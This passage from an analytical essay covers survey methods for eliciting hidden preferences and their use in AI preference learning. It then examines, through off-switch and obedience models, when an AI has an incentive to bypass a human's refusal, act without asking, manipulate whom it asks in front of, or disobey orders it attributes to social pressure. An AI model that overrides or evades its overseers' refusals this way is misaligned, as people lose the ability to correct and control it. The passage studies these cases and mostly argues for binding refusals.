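Randomised response may be worth using despite its extra noise if people lie when asked directly. Warner compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. With 1,000 people, 60% of whom belong to the sensitive group, randomised response has 40% of the direct question's error if a tenth of that group would deny belonging to it when asked directly. If only a twentieth would, randomised response has 36% more error than the direct question. When a tenth would deny it,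 Warner's formulas favour the direct question for samples below about 360 people, because the noise from randomising then outweighs the bias from lying.

The method also protects privacy only partly. In the example, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular person prefers B from 60% to 78%, and a "no" lowers it to 39%. Moving $p$ closer to 0.5 protects people better but increases the variance, and at 0.5 the answers contain no information about people's preferences. Warner's comparison assumes that $p$ is low enough for everyone to tell the truth, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

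### List experiments and questions about other people

The list experiments described earlier hide each person's answer in a total. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users found a chatbot's reply insulting. A random half of the users see three statements: the reply was too long, it answered the question, and it used a word they had to look up. They report only how many are true. The other half see the same list plus "the reply insulted me". If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% felt insulted.

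The estimate is correct only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and if they count it when it applies. If all four statements are true of someone, an honest count reveals that she felt insulted, so designers choose statements that rarely all apply to the same person. Subtracting one average from another also adds noise, so list experiments need many people.

List experiments can also introduce new errors. In the study of Ugandan firms, about 18% of the firms reporting tax evasion through the list did so falsely, compared with 5% under direct questions. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the researchers attributed this to the complexity of the task. In a study of voter turnout, people seem to have given a plausible number without working through the list.

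Researchers can also ask people about others instead of themselves. This might reveal views that people can't admit even to themselves, which lists and spinners can't do. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study in which asking people how their friends and family would vote predicted election results better than asking how they would vote themselves. But the method works only if people know what those around them think. In the earlier example of 100 colleagues, each objector believed that almost everyone approved, so asking about colleagues would have reproduced the mistake.

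### Checks against known outcomes

The most favourable test of these methods comes from a 2011 referendum in Mississippi on whether to declare in the state constitution that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters planning to vote no, but 57.6% did. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election, in 19 counties where they expected people to hide a "no" vote. In those counties 65.3% had voted no, but only 30% of respondents admitted to it when asked directly.

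The table shows each method's average error across the counties, after weighting. A negative number means that the method underestimated the "no" vote.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24 | 19% |
| List experiment | −15 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +7 | under 1% |
| Randomised response | +4 | 13% |

In the endorsement experiment, people rated the state's governor, and a random half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. If this lowered their rating, the researchers took it as a sign of a "no" vote.

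In the randomised response method, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Of those who answered, about 32% said "no". Half of the "no" voters should have tossed heads and said "yes", so doubling that figure gives an estimate that 63% voted "no", which is close to the actual share.

Privacy may not have produced this accuracy. About 65% of those who reported the result of an earlier practice toss said it was heads, so some had probably not tossed a coin or had misreported the result. If the people who didn't toss answered as though they had thrown heads, the estimate falls to about 55%. The script also gave the sensitive vote little protection. Anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" must have thrown tails and not voted yes, so the interviewer could infer their vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues could also compare their estimates only with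 county totals, which don't show whether individuals told the truth.

Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. One prediction in six should succeed, so the researchers could estimate from the excess of claimed wins that about 25% of players cheated. In the second game, players won by rolling a six, and the computer recorded the roll. About 5% cheated. The researchers then asked everyone whether they had been honest, either directly or with one of three kinds of randomised response.

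The crosswise model lets people answer a sensitive question indirectly, without the coin flip used in some randomized-response surveys. A respondent is given the sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether her mother was born in January or February, and says only whether her two answers are the same or different. Supporters argue that the method is easy to understand and that neither reply seems incriminating.

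None of the three indirect methods beat direct questioning overall. In the prediction game, the crosswise model came closest to the true cheating rate, with an estimate of just over 15%, while every other method put it below 5%. But much of that improvement came from false admissions. Almost 30% of the cheats admitted cheating under the crosswise model, compared with 10% under direct questions, but so did about 11% of the honest players, which amounts to about 7 real admissions and 8 false ones per 100 players. In the other game, the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 points, while the direct question was accurate.

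Random answers could explain the false admissions. The crosswise formula counts people who say "same" or "different" at random as if half of them had cheated. If a fifth of players did this, a true cheating rate of 5% would look like 14%. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch defend the model against this explanation in *More than random responding* (2022) and argue that it does reduce socially desirable answering.

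Randomised response can also fail because people understand it well enough to worry that others will read an innocent answer as a confession. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found this fear in nine experiments. Suppose 100 innocent people must say "yes" if a coin comes up heads and answer truthfully if it comes up tails. If 20 of the 50 who throw heads refuse, only 30 people say "yes", and the estimated guilty share is −40%. John and colleagues did obtain negative estimates. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way.

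Bursztyn and colleagues conclude from the studies with individual records that randomised response performs poorly in many settings. An older meta-analysis found that it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average, but confused answers can also produce such a rise. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of people said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

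For most feedback, this evidence favours a direct question that people answer alone over an indirect method that they may misunderstand. Randomised response makes more sense when people have good reason to fear a record of their answers and the developer can run practice rounds and recruit a large sample.

### Paying people for honest answers

A developer can't pay raters for telling the truth about their opinions when there is no record of those opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to reward honesty without one. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. She then earns points if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Her score for answer $k$ is

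$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of their predictions. She earns a second score for predicting accurately.

If 30% of raters choose B and the mean prediction was 20%, each of them earns ln(30/20), or 0.41 points. The other 70% chose A, and if the mean prediction for A was 80%, each of them loses 0.13 points. B earns more even though fewer people chose it, so the method doesn't reward people for following the majority.

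The scoring rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers B has a reason to think B is popular that someone who prefers A lacks. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate B's popularity, so answering B gives her the higher expected score. The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they share a prior, and that the others answer honestly.

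*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so the researchers could identify false claims. The scoring penalised these claims heavily, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully. A related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions such as state capitals and medical diagnoses. Both tests used questions with correct answers, and admitting that you don't recognise a brand is much less risky than stating an unpopular opinion.

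A self-censoring rater will answer honestly only if the payment outweighs her fear. In the example, B earns 0.54 points more than A. At a dollar a point, a rater who would pay more than 54 cents to avoid being known for choosing B still picks A. The size of the payment can also reveal her answer to whoever handles the money. If every rater gives the safe answer and correctly predicts that the others will too, that answer is exactly as common as predicted, so nobody can detect the self-censorship from the scores.

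### Raters who want to steer the model

Standard preference learning can itself reward raters for misreporting their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a result about training data that omits something affecting raters' choices, such as who the rater is. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

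The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. In one example, a chatbot gives advice on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, although the information matters a great deal to the few who need it.

People can also manipulate this rule. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 77.5%. B averages 72.5%, so A comes first. If the 45 pretend to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 55% and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive to lie from voting theory and didn't test whether raters act on it.

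Their own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something is missing from the data. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. Scoring answers by the low end of each range also made the model less likely to prefer harmful ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version that used the low end.

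Mixing public and private ratings in a dataset could help detect self-censorship, because the two groups would disagree. If all the ratings were public and everyone gave the safe answer, the range of ratings would be narrow and the model would look reliable.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether developers can completely remove raters' incentive to lie. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get an AI she likes better by misreporting. Maximising the total value that raters report is not strategyproof. Suppose option $a$ is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while option $b$ is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. Honest reports lead to $a$, with a total of 1. If the first rater claims that $a$ is worth nothing, the reported totals are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so $b$ is chosen. She gains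 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

Removing every incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the total value a method provides to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value. They use a theorem from voting theory, which shows that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, following one of them may leave the other nine with nothing. Because this is a worst-case bound, a typical group with similar preferences could do much better.

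To avoid this loss, they propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons and works out a range of plausible values for each. It then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer, such as length or politeness, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. In the earlier example of ten ratings of a chatbot's caution, the tenth rater could pull the average down to the 46 she wanted by saying 10, but the median stays at 50 whatever she says.

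The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The method approaches the best possible total as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, part of the bound on its shortfall grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, so keeping that part constant with twice as many raters requires four times as many comparisons from each. The proofs assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the AI can adjust each feature independently. These are strong assumptions for a chatbot, and the results are theoretical.

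Strategyproof methods don't make it safer to hold an unpopular opinion. In Kuran's terms, they address intrinsic utility, which is what a rater gains from the outcome, but not reputational utility, which depends on how others see the rater. In the example of the 100 colleagues, the objectors approved in public because of what the others would think of them, and a better rule for combining the ratings wouldn't change that.

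The median method could even make the fear worse. It requires a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, and a long list of one person's choices is easier to trace back to her than a set of anonymous totals. Developers who want both privacy and protection from manipulation therefore have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Logs, AI interviewers and AI raters

A developer could record what users do, such as whether they copy an answer, rephrase the question or leave, instead of asking for their opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend a similar approach for experiments. When people don't know that they are in a study, they have no researcher to impress, and they usually have to give up more to act falsely than to answer falsely. But chatbot users may know that the company keeps logs, and the method covers only observable behaviour. If a user wants to ask about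 a sensitive illness but never does, the logs won't show it.

People's behaviour can also differ from their stated preferences when they aren't hiding anything. Suppose 70 of 100 users open a gossip story, and 30 of those 70 say in an anonymous survey that they would rather not have seen it. Judged by clicks, 70% of users want such stories, but if the survey answers are accurate, at most 40% opened the story and were glad they did. Some of the 30 may be flattering themselves, and others may sincerely want to be protected from a habit. A developer can't tell these groups apart using the logs or the survey, so optimising for clicks means assuming without evidence that all 70 want such stories.

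AI interviewers can collect people's reasons for their choices, which logs don't record. In the interview studies described earlier, some people said they felt less judged by an AI than by a person. However, the alumni who spoke to an automated voice still often denied their poor grades, so removing the human listener isn't enough to ensure honest answers. Interview transcripts can also identify a person far more easily than a choice between two answers can, so they need the same protection as records from any other method.

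Replacing human raters with language models removes the rater's fear, since a model has no colleagues or job. But models have learned from people, and their ratings can be similarly skewed towards acceptable answers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, June 2026) tested three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, on six tweet-labelling tasks. In one set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it according to the dataset's labels. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% as opposed, and the other two each labelled 43.9% as opposed. All three classed too many tweets as neutral.

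The true share of hateful tweets was 43%, but Mistral estimated 75% and Qwen 71%. Zephyr's estimate was exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. A developer who checked only the total would not have noticed these errors.

Kotte also tried instructing the models to be safe and fair, instructing them to act as a mechanical labelling function, and letting them reason before labelling. None of these fixed the errors in all three models. The safety instruction lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, and reasoning raised it to 53.9%, still well below the true figure. These models have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and they were labelling other people's opinions, not comparing chatbot answers. The results are still a reason not to treat AI ratings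 as a neutral benchmark for what people privately think.

### Using these methods in preference data

No developer seems to have published a preference dataset that uses randomised response, list experiments or the Bayesian truth serum to reduce self-censorship. Randomised response would be the easiest to add, because it works on single comparisons. The rating software could reverse each choice with probability 0.3 before storing it. The chance that the stored label favours A would then be

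$$0.3+0.4\,\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

and the developer would fit this formula in place of the usual Bradley-Terry one.

Even if a developer forgot the correction, these reversals would do less damage than self-censorship can. They would only make the preference look weaker, as the randomly flipped labels described earlier do.

Little extra labeling would be required if only a few topics needed protection. Collecting 6.5 times as many labels on 2% of the comparisons increases the total by 11%. But singling out those topics would lead raters to see the topics as sensitive, which is the effect that Bursztyn and colleagues warn about. Raters would also have to trust the software, and a reviewer could no longer tell a careless label from a reversed one.

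A smaller step would be to give a random sample of raters this protection and compare their answers with everyone else's. With 1,000 protected answers, an estimate of 60% support for B has a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. If only 30% chose B in the ordinary ratings, the reward model would probably have learned the wrong preference on that question. The comparison would miss any self-censorship that continued despite the protection, such as by raters who distrusted the software.

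## How correcting for self-censorship weakens an AI's deference

Suppose a developer compares private answers with public ones and finds that people often reject in public what they want in private. An AI with this information can estimate people's preferences more accurately, but it also has a new reason to ignore their objections, because an objection may reflect who is watching instead of what the person wants. The more the AI attributes an objection to social pressure, the less reason it has to stop.

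Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI has reason to defer to a person only if it is both uncertain about what she wants and treats her choices as reliable evidence of it. Correcting for self-censorship can remove that reason without reducing the uncertainty, because it leads the AI to treat her choices as less reliable.

### Pressure to refuse

The off-switch game can show how much pressure this takes. As in the running example, the AI's belief about the private value $U$ of an act is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so acting at once is worth 0.5. Now suppose the human's colleagues distrust the AI, and she refuses any act unless its private value to her exceeds a threshold $c$. Stronger pressure means a higher threshold. If the AI knows $c$, its incentive to wait for her decision is

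$$\Delta(c)=0.5\,\Phi(0.5-c)+\varphi(0.5-c)-0.5.$$

The table gives the results for four thresholds. They are an illustration, not a published finding.

| Threshold $c$ | Acts she refuses | Share of refused acts she would privately welcome | Average private value of a refused act | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pressure) | 31% | 0% | −0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | −0.30 | 0.15 |
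| 1 | 69% | 55% | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 63% | +0.21 | −0.18 |

At every threshold she blocks all the harmful acts, which gains her 0.20 on average. But she also blocks good ones, which loses her 0.05 at $c=0.5$, 0.19 at $c=1$ and 0.38 at $c=1.5$. The gain and loss are equal at a threshold of about 1.02, where the acts she refuses have an average value of zero to her. Above that threshold, an AI that models her correctly bypasses her.

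An AI that ignores the pressure estimates the incentive to wait at 0.20, which is too high, so it always waits. It remains open to correction but learns the wrong preferences. At $c=1$, about 55% of her refusals concern acts she would privately welcome, but the AI treats them all as evidence of harm. If it generalises from her refusals, it will stop proposing things she wants.

The AI may stop asking her even if it isn't sure she is under pressure. If it considers only two possibilities, that she is under no pressure or that her threshold is 1.5, it stops asking once it gives the second a probability above about 53%. Public reports often can't settle a question like this, so the designers' prior about self-censorship could determine whether the AI asks her at all.

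*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds a related effect even when there is no social pressure. If the human can't tell good proposals from bad ones and shuts down both, the AI gains less by asking her.

### Pressure to agree

Now suppose her manager is enthusiastic about the AI and she doesn't want to seem obstructive, so she objects only when $U$ is below $-c$. At $c=1$, the incentive to wait is about 0.10. It stays positive however strong the pressure is, because every act she still blocks is harmful. But she privately opposes about 26% of the acts she permits, and these acts account for about half of the expected harm she would have prevented without the pressure.

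The difference arises because the AI starts out in favour of acting. Pressure to refuse makes her overrule it too often, whereas under pressure to agree she objects too rarely, but with good reason when she does. If the AI's belief had a mean of −0.5, it would start out against acting and the two cases would swap. Strong pressure to agree could then make it drop the act without asking her, which might deprive her of something good but wouldn't impose anything on her. The danger of an AI acting against a person's stated wishes is therefore greatest when it favours an act and the person is under pressure to refuse.

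Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a human vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse for her than stopping it. She can also ask for unnecessary shutdowns and still be vigilant, so pressure to refuse doesn't stop her from being vigilant. Pressure to agree does, and even a perfectly obedient AI can then harm her. This failure is hard to see from the outside because the AI asks, she says yes and it proceeds.

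### Explaining an objection away

In one example from discussions of assistance games, an AI is convinced that a user loves vanilla ice cream, but she asks for chocolate. The AI could decide that she is embarrassed by such a plain taste, trust its own belief over her request, and serve vanilla anyway.

Suppose the AI starts out 90% sure that a user prefers vanilla to chocolate, and assumes that everyone who prefers chocolate asks for it. If it thinks that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate by mistake 5% of the time, her first request for chocolate raises the probability that she prefers it from 10% to 69%, and a second request raises it to 98%. But if the AI thinks that 60% of vanilla lovers are embarrassed and always ask for chocolate, her first request raises the probability only to 16%, and repeating the request doesn't raise it further. If the AI also believed that embarrassed people protest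 more strongly than sincere ones, a strong protest would make it more confident that she prefers vanilla.

Developers can make a similar correction during training. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate the likelihood that a cognitive bias had influenced each rating, and gave suspect ratings less weight. They tested this on questions with known best answers, using simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with the correction gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with less than 2% for models trained with fixed weights. The correction made almost no difference for types of bias that the language model could hardly recognise.

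Horter and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback. They respond that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence is weaker for self-censorship, because self-censorship varies with the topic and the audience, and there is usually no known correct answer to check a reinterpretation against.

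Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick answer A and 30 pick B. If a judging model treats every vote for A as possibly pressured and gives it a weight of 0.4, A's total falls to 28 and B wins. That result is right if 30 of the 70 privately prefer B and wrong if all 70 are sincere, but the ratings are identical in both cases.

### When the AI's model is incomplete

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They prove that if the human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from her orders can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

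The proof assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too much, sometimes so much that blind obedience would have served her better. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book the slower and more expensive of two trains because only that one has wheelchair access. If the assistant's model includes only price and speed, no preference in the model can explain her order, so the assistant books the other train. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but their performance still approached the best possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

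This advice doesn't apply to models of self-censorship. Modeling more of the things a person might want helps the AI make sense of her order, but each added reason why she might not mean what she says gives it another way to dismiss the order.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each of them if that order had been its only evidence about the human's preferences. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so the robot obeys from then on. In their simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

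The safeguard works because an AI with a good model should almost always agree with the first order it receives. This no longer holds when the human self-censors. At a threshold of 1.5, an AI with exactly the right model would disagree with the human on 84% of acts, so a test based on agreement would treat its correct model as faulty.

Checking the AI's predictions instead would have the opposite weakness. Carey describes a robot that mistakenly treats a good act and a bad act as the same. It correctly predicts that the human will choose "the act", passes the test, and then performs the bad one. Similarly, an AI could predict every refusal and still be wrong about the reason for it.

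Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until then.

### Knowing where people give way

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want in order to get its way, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them without giving anything in return.

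Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with simulated recommendation systems that choose one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Some features of a video satisfy the user's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploit their irrationalities. Both kinds make the user more likely to finish the video, but only the first kind benefits them. When a system had full information about its users and chose videos to maximise viewing, users finished 77% of the videos and received an average reward of about −2.4, where 0 means doing something else instead. When a system chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46% but received a reward of about +3.

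Two other systems maximised viewing with partial information about users. One started with information only about their irrationalities and did the most harm at first. The other started with information only about their preferences and did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned about their irrationalities.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and then deducing their values from behaviour. Correcting for self-censorship is an example of the approach they warn against. But all the harmful systems in the simulation had the wrong goal, and their knowledge of people's biases affected how much harm they did, so the simulation doesn't show that this knowledge is harmful in itself. The researchers gave the users' true preferences to the system with the right goal, which no developer could do for real users.

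The warning applies most clearly to an AI that has learned to seek approval. In the illustration, a human who feels free to object permits 69% of acts, while one under pressure to agree permits 93% at $c=1$. An AI that sought permission and understood this pressure could ask the human in front of her manager. It would still obey every refusal, but it would get permission more often. This is a reason to collect feedback privately, such as by secret ballot, which can reveal what people want without teaching the AI which audiences they give in to.

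### Suggestions and binding refusals

One solution is to let the AI use its corrected inferences to decide what to suggest, but require it to obey any explicit refusal, even one it believes was caused by social pressure. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a similar approach called soft paternalism, which it takes from Cass Sunstein. The AI warns the user about risks or suggests alternatives, and she decides once she understands them.

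The rule treats an order differently from a rating. Developers can reasonably correct a rating they think is insincere, because a rating is evidence of what someone wants. But an order to stop still applies even if the person giving it privately wishes she didn't have to.

Carey and Everitt give a formal version with three conditions. The AI must shut down whenever the human tells it to (obedience), it must ensure she asks for a shutdown when she needs one (vigilance), and it must always be possible to shut it down without making her worse off on average (caution). They prove that an AI that meets all three will, on average, leave her no worse off than a neutral outcome would.

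They contrast this with an AI that shuts down when it infers that its user's values call for it. In their example, a chatbot manipulates what its user asks for, works out her real values and then does the opposite of what she asked. It still shuts down exactly when she would really want it to. But if she changed her mind and simply wanted the chatbot to do as she said, it would keep doing the opposite. An AI that overrides refusals it attributes to social pressure has the same defect, because its user can't change its behaviour by telling it that it is wrong.

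In the illustration, the average losses from the two approaches are close. If the AI obeys refusals and the human's threshold really is 1.5, she loses 0.18 compared with an AI that acts without asking. If the AI wrongly believes that her threshold is 1.5 and bypasses her when she is under no pressure, she loses 0.20. The worst cases give a stronger reason to obey. When the AI obeys a refusal, she can never lose more than $c$, because she allows anything worth more than that. When the AI ignores a refusal, her loss has no such limit, and the AI may have missed the danger that she noticed.

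The AI can also try to reduce the pressure instead of guessing the preference it hides. After a refusal in a meeting, it could privately tell her that the option is still open. If this lowered her threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, the incentive to wait would rise from −0.18 to 0.15, and even an AI that models her correctly would prefer to let her decide.

Such suggestions need some care. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, and people often wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motivations, warns that people may feel uncomfortable about how much the system can infer, and suggests letting them edit its proposals. An assistant could therefore tell the user that it can still do the task, without adding that she refused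 only because her boss was there. It should probably offer only once, because repeated offers would pressure her too.

### What binding refusals give up

The most obvious drawback is that the AI will sometimes obey a refusal it correctly believes to be insincere. Suppose a woman whose violent partner is in the room tells her AI assistant to cancel a call to a helpline. The AI may be right that she is afraid, but the rule requires it to cancel the call. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues instead that an AI should learn to override some commands for the sake of people's long-term well-being. A compromise would be to let her tell the AI in advance, in private, which of her later refusals to disregard, so that it would be following her instructions and not its own guess about what she wants.

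Another difficulty is that a refusal can bind the AI only if the AI asks. At a threshold of 1.5, it expects to gain 0.18 by not asking, so it would act without asking and never face a refusal, much as Carey's robots avoided their shutdown button. Designers would therefore have to specify which acts need permission, regardless of what the AI expects to gain by acting alone, and accept the burden of the extra questions.

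This gives up much of the original appeal of value uncertainty, which was that an AI would defer because it was uncertain, without needing a separate rule. Several recent proposals already base deference on something other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which generalises the off-switch game, the AI's incentive to allow oversight comes from the rewards it learns from, not from uncertainty about what the human wants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists corrigibility as a training target, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) would make it the AI's only target.

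Making a person's refusal binding on the AI also doesn't protect people who are under pressure to agree. Designers could treat permission as necessary but not sufficient, so that the AI may hold back if it suspects that someone didn't feel free to object. But they would then have to decide whether that person can insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user could overrule a machine's refusal on safety grounds only if no one else is at risk. A user under pressure from colleagues might then overrule the refusal and accept a risk that she privately fears.

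Finally, Carey and Everitt point out that stopping isn't always safe. Switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, so the AI would have to hand over control in an orderly way. Their condition of caution is meant to cover such cases, but checking caution or vigilance exactly requires knowing what the human values. Only obedience can be defined without that knowledge. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human and favouring acts whose effects are small or reversible.

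## Whether private preferences are the right target

An AI that corrects for self-censorship replaces what people say with what they would choose if no one could find out. Calling this a correction assumes that the hidden preference is the true one and that the AI should serve it. The usual argument is that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, and social pressure changes only what she says. An estimate that removes the pressure is therefore a better guide to her good.

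In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defends using people's own preferences, arguing that nobody has rational grounds for defining another competent adult's interests by values she doesn't hold, and that making her live by those values would be wrong. He also refuses to count preferences that people only pretend to have, for instance because they seem fashionable, even if people eventually convince themselves that they have them. Self-censored reports seem to belong in the same category.

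### Three people with something to hide

Suppose that three people each have an AI assistant:

- A daughter lives in a town that disapproves of educated women. In front of her parents, she tells her assistant that she doesn't want to apply to university. Privately, she does.
- A neighbour publicly welcomes the immigrant family next door. If no one could trace it to him, he would have his assistant harass them until they left.
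- A drinker tells his friends and his assistant that he has given up alcohol. Alone at night, he would order a bottle if no one could find out.

All three would choose differently in secret, so an AI that treats secret choices as true preferences would discount what all three say in public. This is the right result for the daughter. Her wish harms nobody, and she denies it only because of how others would react.

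The correction is just as accurate for the neighbour, who does want the family gone, but an AI that acted on it would do something terrible. The AI therefore needs to know more than what someone wants to decide whether to help him get it.

The drinker's case is different again, because he chose the pressure himself. He told his friends about his decision so that their expectations would help him stick to it. An AI that filtered out their influence would favor the desire to drink that he is trying to resist.

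### Leaving harmful preferences out of the count

The simplest form of preference satisfaction counts every preference by its strength, whatever it is about. This is appealing because nobody, including the developer, decides whose wishes are respectable. But hidden hostility can turn the total against a minority. Suppose that the family would lose 50 units of utility if they were driven out, and that 60 residents would each privately gain 1. If the residents are ashamed to admit this, the AI counts only the loss of 50, so their self-censorship protects the family. Once it corrects for their silence, it also counts the gain of 60, and an AI that maximises the total drives the family out.

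Harsanyi avoids this by excluding from the total what he calls external preferences, which are roughly preferences about how other people's lives should go. The residents' other preferences still count. In an earlier essay, he argued that people take account of each other's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause suffering, however many sadists there are.

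This exclusion is so broad that it also removes a resident's wish that the family be safe. It also requires the AI to know why people want things, because a resident who asks for a quieter street may dislike noise or may dislike the family. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, separately treats personal preferences that are based on external ones. An AI that corrects for self-censorship would have to guess both the preference and the motive behind it.

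Harsanyi would probably say that the drinker's public promise reflects his real preference. He describes a heavy smoker who decides after much thought to quit but usually gives in to the urge to smoke. If the smoker has also sought medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference. Harsanyi's standard is the informed preference, meaning what someone would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Removing the audience doesn't supply that information, so a patient can still prefer the wrong medicine in private.

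The philosopher Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, looks within people's own preferences for reasons to ignore some of them. The drinker wishes he didn't want to drink, so ignoring his craving respects his own view of it. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. In Goodin's most ambitious argument, a sadist finds humiliating a person more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises human dignity, so he has an implicit interest in that recognition. This argument doesn't apply to the neighbour, who may take no pleasure in humiliating the family and only want them to leave.

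A legal right blocks a bad outcome even if most people want it. Goodin thinks this isn't enough, because counting people's contempt for someone insults that person even if it doesn't affect the outcome. He would leave the contempt out of the count. As a modest step, he suggests barring insults to groups of citizens from parliamentary debates. Racist legislators could still vote as they liked, and everyone might know why, but the legislature would not officially acknowledge their racism. Goodin admits that this would be little more than "a polite fiction", but he considers it valuable. An AI that inferred the legislators' real motives and included them in its calculations would undo this fiction.

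The main difficulty is that a repressive norm can also shape what people want to want. The daughter may have been raised to believe that studying is selfish, so that she wishes she had no interest in it. Under the rule that helps the drinker, the AI would then ignore her interest in studying. To treat the two differently, the AI would have to judge which of them formed the higher-level wish freely, which is the same kind of question it was trying to answer. Goodin also relies on elections to check officials who ignore the wrong preferences, but a user may never find out that her assistant is discounting her wishes.

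### Having to give reasons in public

A secret ballot lets people say what they want without pressure, but it also means that they don't have to justify their choices. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts two views of politics. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences, the decisive political act is a secret vote, and politics usually aims at the best compromise between fixed private interests. Others deny that political behaviour is private in this sense. In a public debate, a speaker can't just say that a policy is good for him. He has to appeal to reasons that others could share, and someone who does this for long enough may come to take those reasons seriously.

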